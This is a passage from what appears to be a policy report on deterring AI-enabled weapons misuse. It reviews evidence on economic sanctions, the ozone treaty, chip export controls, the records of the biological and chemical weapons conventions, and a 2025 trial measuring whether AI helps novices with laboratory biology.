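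But governments choose whether to accept enforcement, and those that already intend to comply have the least to fear from it, so some of the difference may come from the kind of government that signs such a treaty. The team also found the largest effects when it measured from a treaty's signing, smaller ones from ratification, and none from the date the treaty came into force. This adds to the doubt, because if penalties caused most of the effect, it should have grown once they became law.

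Smaller groups also seemed to negotiate more effective treaties. Poirier said that groups of fewer than five or so countries did better than groups of hundreds. He and Hoffman suggest that negotiators weaken a text each time they accommodate another country. A ban on malicious uses of AI needs nearly every country to join, so its drafters would be under pressure to weaken the penalties that seem to matter most.

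### How often sanctions work

Enforcement against a government usually means economic sanctions. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, splitting some to make 204 cases. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success, so a successful case needs at least a 3 on both. A 9 means only that sanctions contributed modestly to a goal that the country partly achieved.

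| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a political prisoner | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratization | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening an adversary's military | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

Making a government give up a weapon would belong in one of the rows with a success rate of about 30%. Targeted sanctions, which hit particular industries or goods instead of a whole economy, seem to succeed less often. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) put their success rate at about 20%, compared with 40% for conventional trade and financial sanctions.

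Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed an earlier edition of the same dataset, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of them. He judged that military force had settled 18 of the 40. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. He argues that sanctions rarely work because nationalism makes people willing to suffer for their country's policies, modern states find substitutes for what they can't import, and rulers shift the hardship onto their opponents.

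The disagreement is partly over what counts as success. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions that helped, even alongside diplomacy or force, whereas Pape counts only what sanctions achieve alone. His stricter standard is the right one for a nuclear power, because other states would hardly dare to use force against it, but the looser standard is fair for a weaker state. The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) noted that optimists and sceptics had both used the 34% figure to support their case.

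The political scientist David Baldwin went further than Hufbauer and counted a sanction as partly successful if it harmed the target at all. Pape objected that no sanction could fail by that standard. He is right about sanctions meant to change the target's mind, but deterrence is also aimed at onlookers, and harm that does not change one offender's behaviour may still discourage others.

There is some evidence that sanctions deter. Petrescu (2007), cited by Hufbauer and colleagues, found that sanctions against one party to a military conflict made it, and other countries in a similar position, somewhat less likely to enter new conflicts over the next five years. This finding is more relevant to an AI protocol than the success rates in the table, which measure whether sanctions made a government reverse something it was already doing. The effect was modest, though, and starting a war is much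 easier to detect than making a biological weapon.

### Threats that leave no sanction to count

A sanction that works as a threat never has to be imposed, so a list of imposed sanctions leaves out many of the successes. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) explained why this bias could be large. Sanctions cost both sides money, and a target that would eventually give in does better to give in at once. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets that have decided to endure them. Only five of 116 cases in the earlier Hufbauer data ended at the threat stage, and four of those five were rated complete successes.

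Governments often make such threats in private, so Drezner studied American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental protection, where the threats were public. Many disputes ended before Washington imposed sanctions, and the threats won significantly larger concessions than the sanctions did. Governments may concede more easily on these issues than on weapons. Drezner answered that most of Hufbauer's cases also involved modest demands, but the 2007 edition puts only 43 of its 204 cases in that category. His evidence makes it likely that the usual success rates are too low, but it doesn't show by how much for weapons.

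*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers sanctions that were only threatened as well as those imposed. Its dataset, TIES, has 1,412 cases, of which 567, or 40%, never went beyond a threat. Some of those threats worked, and in others the sender backed down. TIES gives no single success rate because it records partial concessions, negotiated settlements and stalemates separately, so the rate depends on which of these a researcher counts as successes. Almost half of the cases are purely about trade, so an overall rate would also be a poor guide to arms control.

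Even TIES leaves out most of the threats that matter here. A treaty penalty is a standing threat to every country, like the American laws that promise sanctions on any country that tests a nuclear device. Morgan and colleagues excluded standing threats against countries that comply, because most of those countries never intended to break the rules and counting them would make threats look far too effective. The dataset therefore includes countries that later break such a law but omits those that wanted to break it and decided against it.

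The table of sanctions is compatible with a penalty that deters most would-be violators and with one that deters none. Suppose governments are tempted to break a ban 100 times, the threat of sanctions stops them 80 times, and sanctions reverse six of the 20 violations. The recorded success rate is 30%, although the penalty prevented or reversed 86 of the 100 potential violations. If the threat had stopped nobody and sanctions had reversed 30 of the 100 violations, the recorded rate would also be 30%.

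Hufbauer and colleagues also found that, in sanctions cases with major military or policy goals, trade between the sanctioning country and its target was 50% higher in those that succeeded than in those that failed. That fits the argument that a country with more to lose is easier to restrain, and gives some support to critics of chip controls who want trade to stay open.

### Trade and payments in the Montreal Protocol

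The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, made good use of a trade threat. It required its parties to stop importing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans, from countries outside the treaty, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. The parties extended the import ban to goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Countries outside the treaty could keep trading if they showed that they were meeting its limits, so the penalty depended on conduct rather than membership. Each new member also shrank the market available to countries outside the treaty, giving them another reason to join.

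The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries an extra ten years to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals and, from 1991, money from a fund that paid the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined only after governments had agreed to create the fund. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion, every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty, and the world has phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting chemicals.

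AI misuse shares few of the features that made trade restrictions work against CFCs. CFCs were a traded product, so governments could ban trade in what they wanted to eliminate. Using AI to design a virus is not a traded product, so a trade penalty would have to fall on something else, such as chips, cloud services or ordinary goods, most of which have nothing to do with the offence. Losing access to export markets would not influence terrorists, though it might influence a country whose cloud companies wanted foreign customers and could keep them only by checking who was renting their machines.

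Manufacturers could also earn money from substitutes for CFCs. An army that gives up drones able to finish an attack after jamming can use drones under continuous human control instead, but they are less effective. Someone who wants to kill many people has no harmless alternative. A ban on harmful uses has one advantage over the ozone treaty, because medical researchers and other legitimate users would not have to replace anything.

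*The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of two decades of research, calls a problem "benign" when countries want the same outcome and more "malign" as their interests diverge. It reports that some researchers regard ozone as a benign problem for the European Community, which helps explain how quickly its members met their targets. By this definition, biological weapons are a fairly benign problem for most states, while autonomous weapons are a malign one.

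CFCs also leave evidence in the air. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. In contrast, an AI model that helps someone design a toxin releases nothing that a distant instrument could measure.

The payments would be easier to copy. Rich countries could pay for poorer ones to screen orders for synthetic DNA, train investigators and write the necessary laws. This would help governments that want to comply but can't afford to, though it would not change the mind of a government that wants the weapon.

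### What an AI protocol could threaten

Loss of market access is the broadest penalty. The IDAIS scientists wanted to apply it to countries whose AI rules failed an international audit. The ozone treaty is one precedent. Another is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists countries with weak rules against money laundering and urges other countries to take measures against the worst. The threat works on governments that need foreign banks, but North Korea has made few concessions in more than a decade on the list.

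Sanctions are hard to carry out against a large trading partner. Hufbauer and colleagues describe how competing interests lead governments to soften their own sanctions. In 1988 the Reagan administration tried to force Manuel Noriega from power in Panama without lasting damage to the country's economy, and repeatedly weakened its sanctions with exemptions. Noriega stayed in power until the United States invaded in December 1989, under President George H. W. Bush. The United States later waived penalties on European companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas. An embargo on China or the United States over a disputed drone attack would meet far more resistance from the companies and workers who would lose money from it.

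Automatic return of sanctions, or "snapback", is meant to get round this reluctance. The precedent is Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a participant in the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could use its veto to bring the sanctions back but not to block them. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China called the move invalid, which exposed the weakness of snapback. It restores a legal duty to impose sanctions but relies on each government to carry it out. Snapback also requires sanctions to have been agreed in advance, so an AI protocol could use it against a permanent member only if that country had already approved a list of sanctions against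 itself.

Neither of these penalties does much against a lone attacker or a small group, because they have no exports to embargo. National criminal law is effective against them, and Security Council Resolution 1540 is the obvious model for requiring it. Since 2004, the resolution has obliged every state to adopt and enforce laws that bar non-state actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control the materials. The Council imposed this on all UN members without their ratification. The resolution applies whatever tools an offender uses, so it already covers someone who makes a biological weapon with a chatbot's help.

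*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention already provide a legal basis for compulsory screening of DNA orders, and that governments need only clarify this. It says even a clarification is likely to be difficult in the present political climate, and warns that a supplier in any unregulated country could become a safe haven. Resolution 1540 does little to prevent that. It calls for "appropriate" and "effective" laws but sets no minimum sentence or standard of policing, so a state can pass a severe law and never investigate anyone. The committee that oversees the resolution collects reports from governments but cannot punish them.

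Personal criminal liability would apply to officials and commanders even when their own courts protect them. The International Criminal Court can try individuals for war crimes, and in 2017 its members agreed to add the use of biological weapons to the list, though only for countries that accept the amendment. The United States, China and Russia do not belong to the court, and it has no police. In 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over the deportation of Ukrainian children. Mongolia, a member, had a duty to arrest him when he visited in September 2024 but did not. A warrant does restrict where an official can travel, and it may matter more to a scientist or company director who hopes to work abroad.

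### Why withholding chips requires control of chips

The penalty most directly related to the offence would be cutting a violator off from AI chips and cloud services. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a version of this for an agreement on the most advanced AI systems. Members would regulate those systems at home and share the benefits, and a state that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to the best hardware and software. He cites as a precedent Cocom, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls during the Cold War. Chips give a coalition more power over a buyer than most goods do, because so few countries control the supply. O'Keefe notes that the United States and its allies contributed more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain, and that a single Dutch company, ASML, made the machines needed for the most advanced chips.

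The penalty takes effect slowly, because chips a country already owns keep working for years, and a government that planned to break the ban could stockpile them first. It also does nothing about programs that run on a laptop. O'Keefe acknowledges that China is trying to build its own chip industry. If it succeeds, the threat will be weaker against the country that is most important to influence.

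A larger problem for critics of chip controls is that the members would need such controls in place before they could make the threat. To cut off any country that uses AI to make a biological weapon, for example, they would need a licensing system that lets them refuse exports. They would also have to track chips after the first sale, or the country would buy them through intermediaries, and cloud companies would have to identify their customers, or it would rent what it couldn't buy. Chips the country already has could be stopped only if manufacturers had built in a way to disable them before anyone knew which buyer would break the rules.

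All this has to be in place before anyone violates the protocol, so a use-based protocol with this penalty would need much of the licensing and tracking that its supporters hoped to avoid. O'Keefe makes the same point about his own scheme, in which the power to exclude states from chips and data centres "undergirds the whole agreement".

Cutting off chip sales as a penalty would still differ from a standing export ban, because a country that kept the rules could buy as many chips as it liked. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, which weakens the threat to stop them. Supporters of a ban on uses could reasonably argue for holding chip controls in reserve, but they could not then claim that their proposal avoids regulating chips.

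Drafters could omit the penalty, but they would then have to rely mainly on general trade and financial sanctions against a government. Such sanctions have achieved major policy changes in about 30% of cases.

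## What the bans on biological and chemical weapons show

Two treaties already ban weapons the way a use-based AI protocol would, by forbidding a purpose without banning the equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) took effect in 1975 and has 189 members, according to CBW Events (2025), a service that reports on the treaty's meetings. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) took effect in 1997 and has 193, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two records gives some idea of what inspection adds to a ban. The comparison is rough because germs are also easier to hide than chemical stockpiles.

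### Banning a purpose

Article I of the BWC bars members from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring biological agents and toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This rule, known as the general-purpose criterion, takes the place of a list of banned agents. A laboratory may grow a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to show a peaceful purpose for growing tonnes of it.

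The CWC applies the same rule to poisons. Article II of the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) counts every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Even then, the type and quantity have to fit the purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry and medicine, protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement. A water company can therefore own as much chlorine as it needs, but a cylinder of that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when a helicopter crew drops it on a town.

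Governments can still argue about whether a use has a permitted purpose. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages, and about 130 hostages died. Russia could describe this as law enforcement, a purpose the CWC permits. CWC members did not decide until 2021 that spraying such chemicals doesn't qualify as permitted law enforcement.

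Neither treaty needs an amendment to cover weapons designed with AI. A virus that a model helped to design is still a biological agent, and using it as a weapon is not a peaceful purpose. BWC members confirmed this in 2016, when they agreed that Article I applies to all developments in the life sciences "and in other fields of science relevant to the Convention", as recorded in *Science and technology* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The CWC also covers poisons that nobody has invented yet.

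A new protocol would therefore matter mainly at the design stage. Article I of the BWC forbids developing an agent but doesn't mention research, and a genetic sequence on a hard drive is not clearly an agent. A protocol could make it a crime to use AI to design such a sequence for hostile purposes, even if no one had yet produced the agent. It could also require precautions from AI developers and DNA suppliers, whom the BWC doesn't mention, and provide the inspectors and penalties that the treaty lacks.

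However, extending the ban to designs would make violations harder to prove. Both treaties let inspectors infer intent from types and quantities of material. Tonnes of anthrax are good evidence of a weapons programme, but a conversation with a chatbot has no comparable quantity. A ban on uses of AI would still depend on judging purpose, without much of the physical evidence that makes this workable under the treaties.

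### The Soviet violation

The BWC leaves enforcement mostly to its members. Each must take any measures necessary to prevent violations on its own territory, and Resolution 1540 later reinforced this duty with regard to terrorists and other non-state actors. Members can consult one another about suspected violations, and Article VI lets any of them complain to the UN Security Council, which may investigate.

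The drafters did consider inspection. *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes, 2023) quotes a British minister who told negotiators in 1969 that verification was "simply not possible in the field of biological warfare". The minister argued that weapons makers and doctors need the same agents, and that a building the size of a small house or large garage could produce enough for military use. Britain still proposed a ban, with stronger arrangements for investigating alleged attacks than the final treaty contained.

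The Soviet Union, one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention alongside Britain and the United States, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Shortly before the treaty took effect, Soviet leaders expanded the work under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its leaders apparently assumed that the United States, which had renounced biological weapons in 1969, was secretly doing the same.

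In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980 but had no right to inspect the plant. It never took a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation.

Better information did not lead to punishment either. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. The British and American governments protested to Mikhail Gorbachev in private, because they did not want to endanger his reforms or the nuclear arms talks. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Russia then agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but a dispute over access to military sites ended the visits within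 a few years.

In terms of the earlier inequality, detection and attribution had become fairly good by 1990, but the chance of enforcement was still close to zero. The Soviet Union also broke the treaty for 17 years before admitting it. With the payoffs used earlier for the repeated game, retaliation after 17 years would deter only a government that valued each year at least 96% as much as the year before. That calculation also assumes that the other side retaliates once it finds out, but the United States did not resume making biological weapons.

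Russia has since made the only formal complaint under Article VI. In 2022 it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories, which both denied, and asked the Security Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The complaint had little evidence behind it, but the vote showed that the Council cannot convict or credibly clear a permanent member or its ally, which would matter in a stronger case.

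### The verification protocol that failed in 2001

After the Cold War, BWC members tried to add inspections. Feakes recounts that in 1992 and 1993 government experts examined 21 possible measures, from satellite surveillance to sampling and interviews, and concluded that some would strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. The members' working draft grew to 23 articles, with 1,100 pairs of square brackets around wording they had not agreed on, so in April 2001 the chairman offered his own compromise text.

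The chairman's text would have created an organisation much like the OPCW, with three main tools. Every year, governments would declare relevant activities and facilities, such as high-security laboratories. Inspectors would visit some of the declared sites, chosen at random, to check that the declarations were accurate. Any member could request an investigation of a suspicious outbreak or facility.

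The United States rejected the text in July 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats, who could work at undeclared sites or clean up before a visit, and that honest countries would expose their defences against biological attack and their drug companies' commercial secrets. The officials also feared that it would weaken export controls.

A hypothetical example shows why false alarms worried the critics. Suppose 1,000 declared laboratories include two that secretly work on weapons, and a visit raises suspicion at half of the guilty ones and 5% of the innocent ones. Visiting them all would cast suspicion on one weapons laboratory and about 50 innocent ones. Any test for a rare offence has this problem when legitimate work looks much like the offence.

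Supporters answered that a suspicion raised by a visit would lead to questions and perhaps an investigation, not a conviction, and that most honest laboratories could clear themselves. A cheating government would have to keep its work away from any site that foreigners might visit, which would make a large programme slower and more expensive. Regular visits would also reassure governments that might otherwise arm themselves out of fear, as Soviet leaders apparently did. Several countries had held practice visits and found that companies could protect their secrets by covering equipment or restricting access to certain rooms.

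Both sides had a good argument, but about programmes of different sizes. The critics were probably right that inspectors would miss a small team. Declarations and visits would have made a programme on the Soviet scale much harder to hide, because it needed large fermenters, test ranges and thousands of staff. If AI lets a small team do work that once needed a large institute, the American objection becomes stronger.

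American opposition was decisive, though Feakes notes that some other members also refused to negotiate from the chairman's text and many wanted changes to it. The talks ended without even an agreed report.

### The talks that reopened the question

BWC members formally returned to verification only in December 2022, when they created a working group to propose ways of strengthening the treaty. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal.

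Support for verification now comes from some unexpected governments. CBW Events' *The Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) reports that in November 2025 China called for a binding protocol with "an effective verification mechanism". Two months earlier, President Trump had promised the UN General Assembly an AI system that everyone could trust to verify the ban. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, doubted whether governments would trust a system whose reasoning nobody could follow. The offer also did not settle the US position on a treaty, and at the working group's session in August 2026 the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

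Sanctions were even more contentious, and probably the hardest subject of all, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The dispute is partly about export licences. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them biological equipment, while exporters insist on their right to refuse. Countries that cannot agree on whether a government may refuse to export a fermenter are unlikely to agree soon on a schedule of severe penalties for everyone. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on weapons of mass destruction, also lists transfer controls among the most contested issues.

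UN staff calculated that, by the end of August's session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5% of the draft report. This figure overstates how close the group was to success, because agreement on each paragraph is provisional until members accept the whole text, and the remaining disputes included the role of consensus itself. Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions. In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, is optimistic about a deal but warns that without one "the whole process risks imploding".

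The group was therefore in a precarious position going into December 2026. It had missed its target of finishing by the end of 2025, and only five working days remained, at a session scheduled for 7–11 December. The annual meeting of BWC members, due to follow on 14–16 December, offers little reason for confidence. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) describes how Russia's procedural objections reduced the 2025 meeting to a single day without substantive debate. The two previous annual meetings had also failed to discuss substance.

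Even if BWC members adopted the whole draft under discussion, it would not create an inspectorate. It would set up another working group to study ways of "detecting and deterring non-compliance", as reported by CBW Events (2025). Members would then have to approve the group's ideas, and their next full review of the treaty is due in 2027. A quarter of a century after the first protocol failed, they had still not agreed whether to negotiate another.

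### Inspecting chemical plants and destroying stocks

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) relies first on its members to report their own weapons. A new member has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons and the factories that made them. It must then destroy the weapons at its own expense while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch.

Members also declare much of their civilian chemical industry. How closely inspectors look depends on which of three lists, called schedules, a chemical is on. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use, and each country may hold no more than a tonne of them in total. The chemicals in Schedule 2 have limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and factories now use to make plastics. Inspectors visit declared plants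 to check the equipment and records against the declaration, and before the pandemic they made about 240 such visits a year.

By July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile, CWC members had eliminated all 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent they had declared. Russia and the United States had owned more than 90% of it. NACWC's *Information About the Convention* explains that the treaty envisaged destruction within ten years, with one possible extension. Russia and the United States missed even the extended deadline of 2012, and no one punished them. They finished because they had decided that the weapons were dangerous to store and no longer worth keeping. This is how a stag hunt should work, with inspectors reassuring each side that the other was destroying its weapons too.

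The CWC also uses trade as an incentive to join. Since 2000, it has barred its members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997 partly to avoid losing export markets. The ozone treaty used the same incentive.

Routine visits cannot find a weapon at an undeclared site, so the treaty also lets any member demand a search anywhere on another member's territory, called a challenge inspection. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority. The accused country cannot refuse. It gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, and must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. It can still cover sensitive equipment and negotiate over which rooms they enter.

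No government used this power to demand an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A government may have to reveal a spy or an intercepted call to direct inspectors to the right building. If they find nothing, the accused country will claim vindication. It may also demand an inspection in return. The delay of up to four and a half days after inspectors arrive would give a country ample time to delete computer files, though not enough to hide a thousand tonnes of nerve agent.

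The general-purpose criterion covers every poison, but inspectors' routine work depends largely on the schedules and on declarations. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by a group of scientific advisers, predicts that AI tools will help find new toxic chemicals and new ways of making old ones from ingredients that no schedule lists. Automated laboratories operated from another country could also remove some of the signs that have traditionally revealed weapons work. The advisers recommend using AI to map these possibilities in advance and to search declarations for inconsistencies, with human experts making the final judgement. These measures could help inspectors, but would not give them access to an undeclared site.

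### How Syria kept using chemical weapons

Syria tested almost every part of this system. In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes against the government of Bashar al-Assad, and Russia helped arrange an alternative. Syria joined the CWC in September and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014, despite the civil war, ships had taken all of them abroad for destruction.

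The threat of force had achieved a great deal, but it did not end the attacks. By April 2014, before the last shipment left, investigators were receiving reports of helicopters dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns. Chlorine is not on any schedule because water companies and factories everywhere use it, so the government could easily keep a supply. The government had replaced a weapon that inspectors could count with one that only the general-purpose criterion covered. It had also concealed part of its older programme, and it repeatedly amended its declaration as inspectors found traces of undeclared agents.

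The OPCW sent a fact-finding team to Syria in 2014, but the team could say only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW investigative team with authority to name culprits. It blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks, and later for a sarin attack that killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. It also blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard agent.

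In 2013 the Security Council agreed to impose measures if Syria broke its promises. But imposing them required another vote, and in February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a sanctions resolution. Over the next 14 months Russia vetoed five more resolutions on chemical weapons in Syria, including three that would have extended the joint investigation, which ended in November 2017. Under a snapback rule, sanctions would have taken effect unless the Council voted to stop them, so Syria's accusers on the Council could have used their vetoes to keep the sanctions in place.

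Individual governments then acted without the Council. Three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it said the aircraft had taken off from. The base was operating again within about a day. A year later, a chlorine attack killed 43 people in Douma, and the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites connected with the weapons programme.

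OPCW members also got around the veto, because their annual conference can decide by a two-thirds majority. In June 2018 a special session gave the OPCW permanent authority to identify attackers, and its new team blamed the Syrian air force for the attack on Douma and several others. In April 2021, seven years after the first reports of chlorine attacks, the members suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office in the organisation, the first time they had punished a member in this way. The full extent of the concealment began to emerge only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The new government admitted inspectors, and the OPCW said it suspected chemical weapons activity at more than 100 sites, far more than Assad had declared.

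### Did the violators pay enough?

| | BWC | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | An annual exchange of information that nobody checks | Compulsory, for weapons and much of industry |
| Routine inspections | None | About 240 industrial visits a year before the pandemic |
| When a member suspects another | Consultation or a complaint to the Security Council | Challenge inspection, unused for at least 25 years |
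| Declared stocks destroyed | No verified total | 72,304 tonnes, the entire declared stock |
| Best-documented violator | Soviet Union | Syria |
| What it suffered for the violation | Private protests | Two rounds of air strikes, Western sanctions and a suspended vote |

The Soviet leadership faced almost no consequences for violating the BWC, so the treaty's record offers no evidence that its penalties deter. The treaty may still have helped. Most members have never shown any sign of wanting biological weapons, and Guthrie credits the treaty with a major part in keeping them from spreading. That effect is hard to separate from the effect of the weapons' military drawbacks.

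Assad's government was punished for its chemical attacks, but only occasionally. UN and OPCW investigators blamed it for at least nine attacks, and only two of those led to air strikes. The Global Public Policy Institute, a Berlin research group, counted more than 300 chemical attacks during the war and attributed nearly all of them to the government. On that count, fewer than one attack in a hundred brought a military response. If Assad expected those odds, then to deter him, the harm from each strike would have had to be more than a hundred times the benefit he hoped to gain from an attack, and a day's disruption at an airbase was far less than that.

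The strikes may nevertheless have had some effect. Chemical attacks continued after the American missiles of 2017, but reports of them became rare after the larger operation in 2018. However, Assad's forces captured most of the remaining rebel areas around Damascus and in the south within a few months, so he had less use for the weapons. The stronger evidence for deterrence is from 2013, when the government gave up its declared stockpile under a specific threat from a country able to carry it out, although it then continued chemical attacks using chlorine.

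A nuclear power is harder still to punish. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes. Six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet scientists. A local woman later died from the same poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it, and Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. No government requested a challenge inspection. In 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok. If Russia was responsible for both attacks, as Western governments say, the expulsions did not deter it.

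Inspections worked best where there were large stocks to count and the owners were willing to give them up. They were much less effective against hidden reserves, everyday chemicals and small quantities of poison. AI misuse is closer to these harder cases. The treaties' penalties matter even less to a group such as Islamic State, which had no OPCW voting rights to lose and was already under attack from several air forces when it used mustard agent.

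## What experiments show about AI and biological attacks

A group with no treaty rights to lose still has to make its weapon, and biological weapons are hard to make. In the deterrence inequality, this difficulty lowers s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and raises C, the cost of the attempt. AI could make these weapons somewhat easier to build by supplying expertise that an attacker lacks. AI developers and laboratory suppliers can try to make them harder to build again.

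The first experiments were paper exercises. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one that RAND published in 2024, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a chatbot as well. The chatbot made no significant difference to how workable the plans were. RAND used models from the summer of 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

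### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work. Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Between June and August 2025, participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped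 pay for the trial but had no authority over its design.

The team's main measure, chosen in advance, was the share of people who completed all three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance.

With so few successes, the comparison could have missed a substantial effect. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8% and put it ahead, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates it observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success with AI.

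People with AI had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of completing a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have lowered their chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

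That interval covers very different levels of danger. In the earlier example, 1,000 undeterred attackers, each with a 0.1% chance of success, had a 63% chance of at least one success. Multiplying each attacker's chance by 1.4 raises that 63% to 75%. Using the bottom of the interval instead would give 52%, and using the top would give 93%. A real attack has many steps, so the multiplier for one task is only a rough guide to the effect on a whole attack. The trial makes a tenfold effect on a typical task look unlikely, but it doesn't rule out an effect large enough to matter.

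The trial was easier than real life in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, so they never had to buy anything suspicious or hide their work, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, because they had only eight weeks and could not ask another person for help. A researcher who helped to run the trial writes in an essay for METR (2026) that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect outside the laboratory.

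Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the current risk after seeing the result. That seems reasonable for the risk from beginners using mid-2025 models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* points out that estimating the risk of an attack from this result takes further judgements about matters the trial didn't cover.

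### Bad advice or unpractised hands

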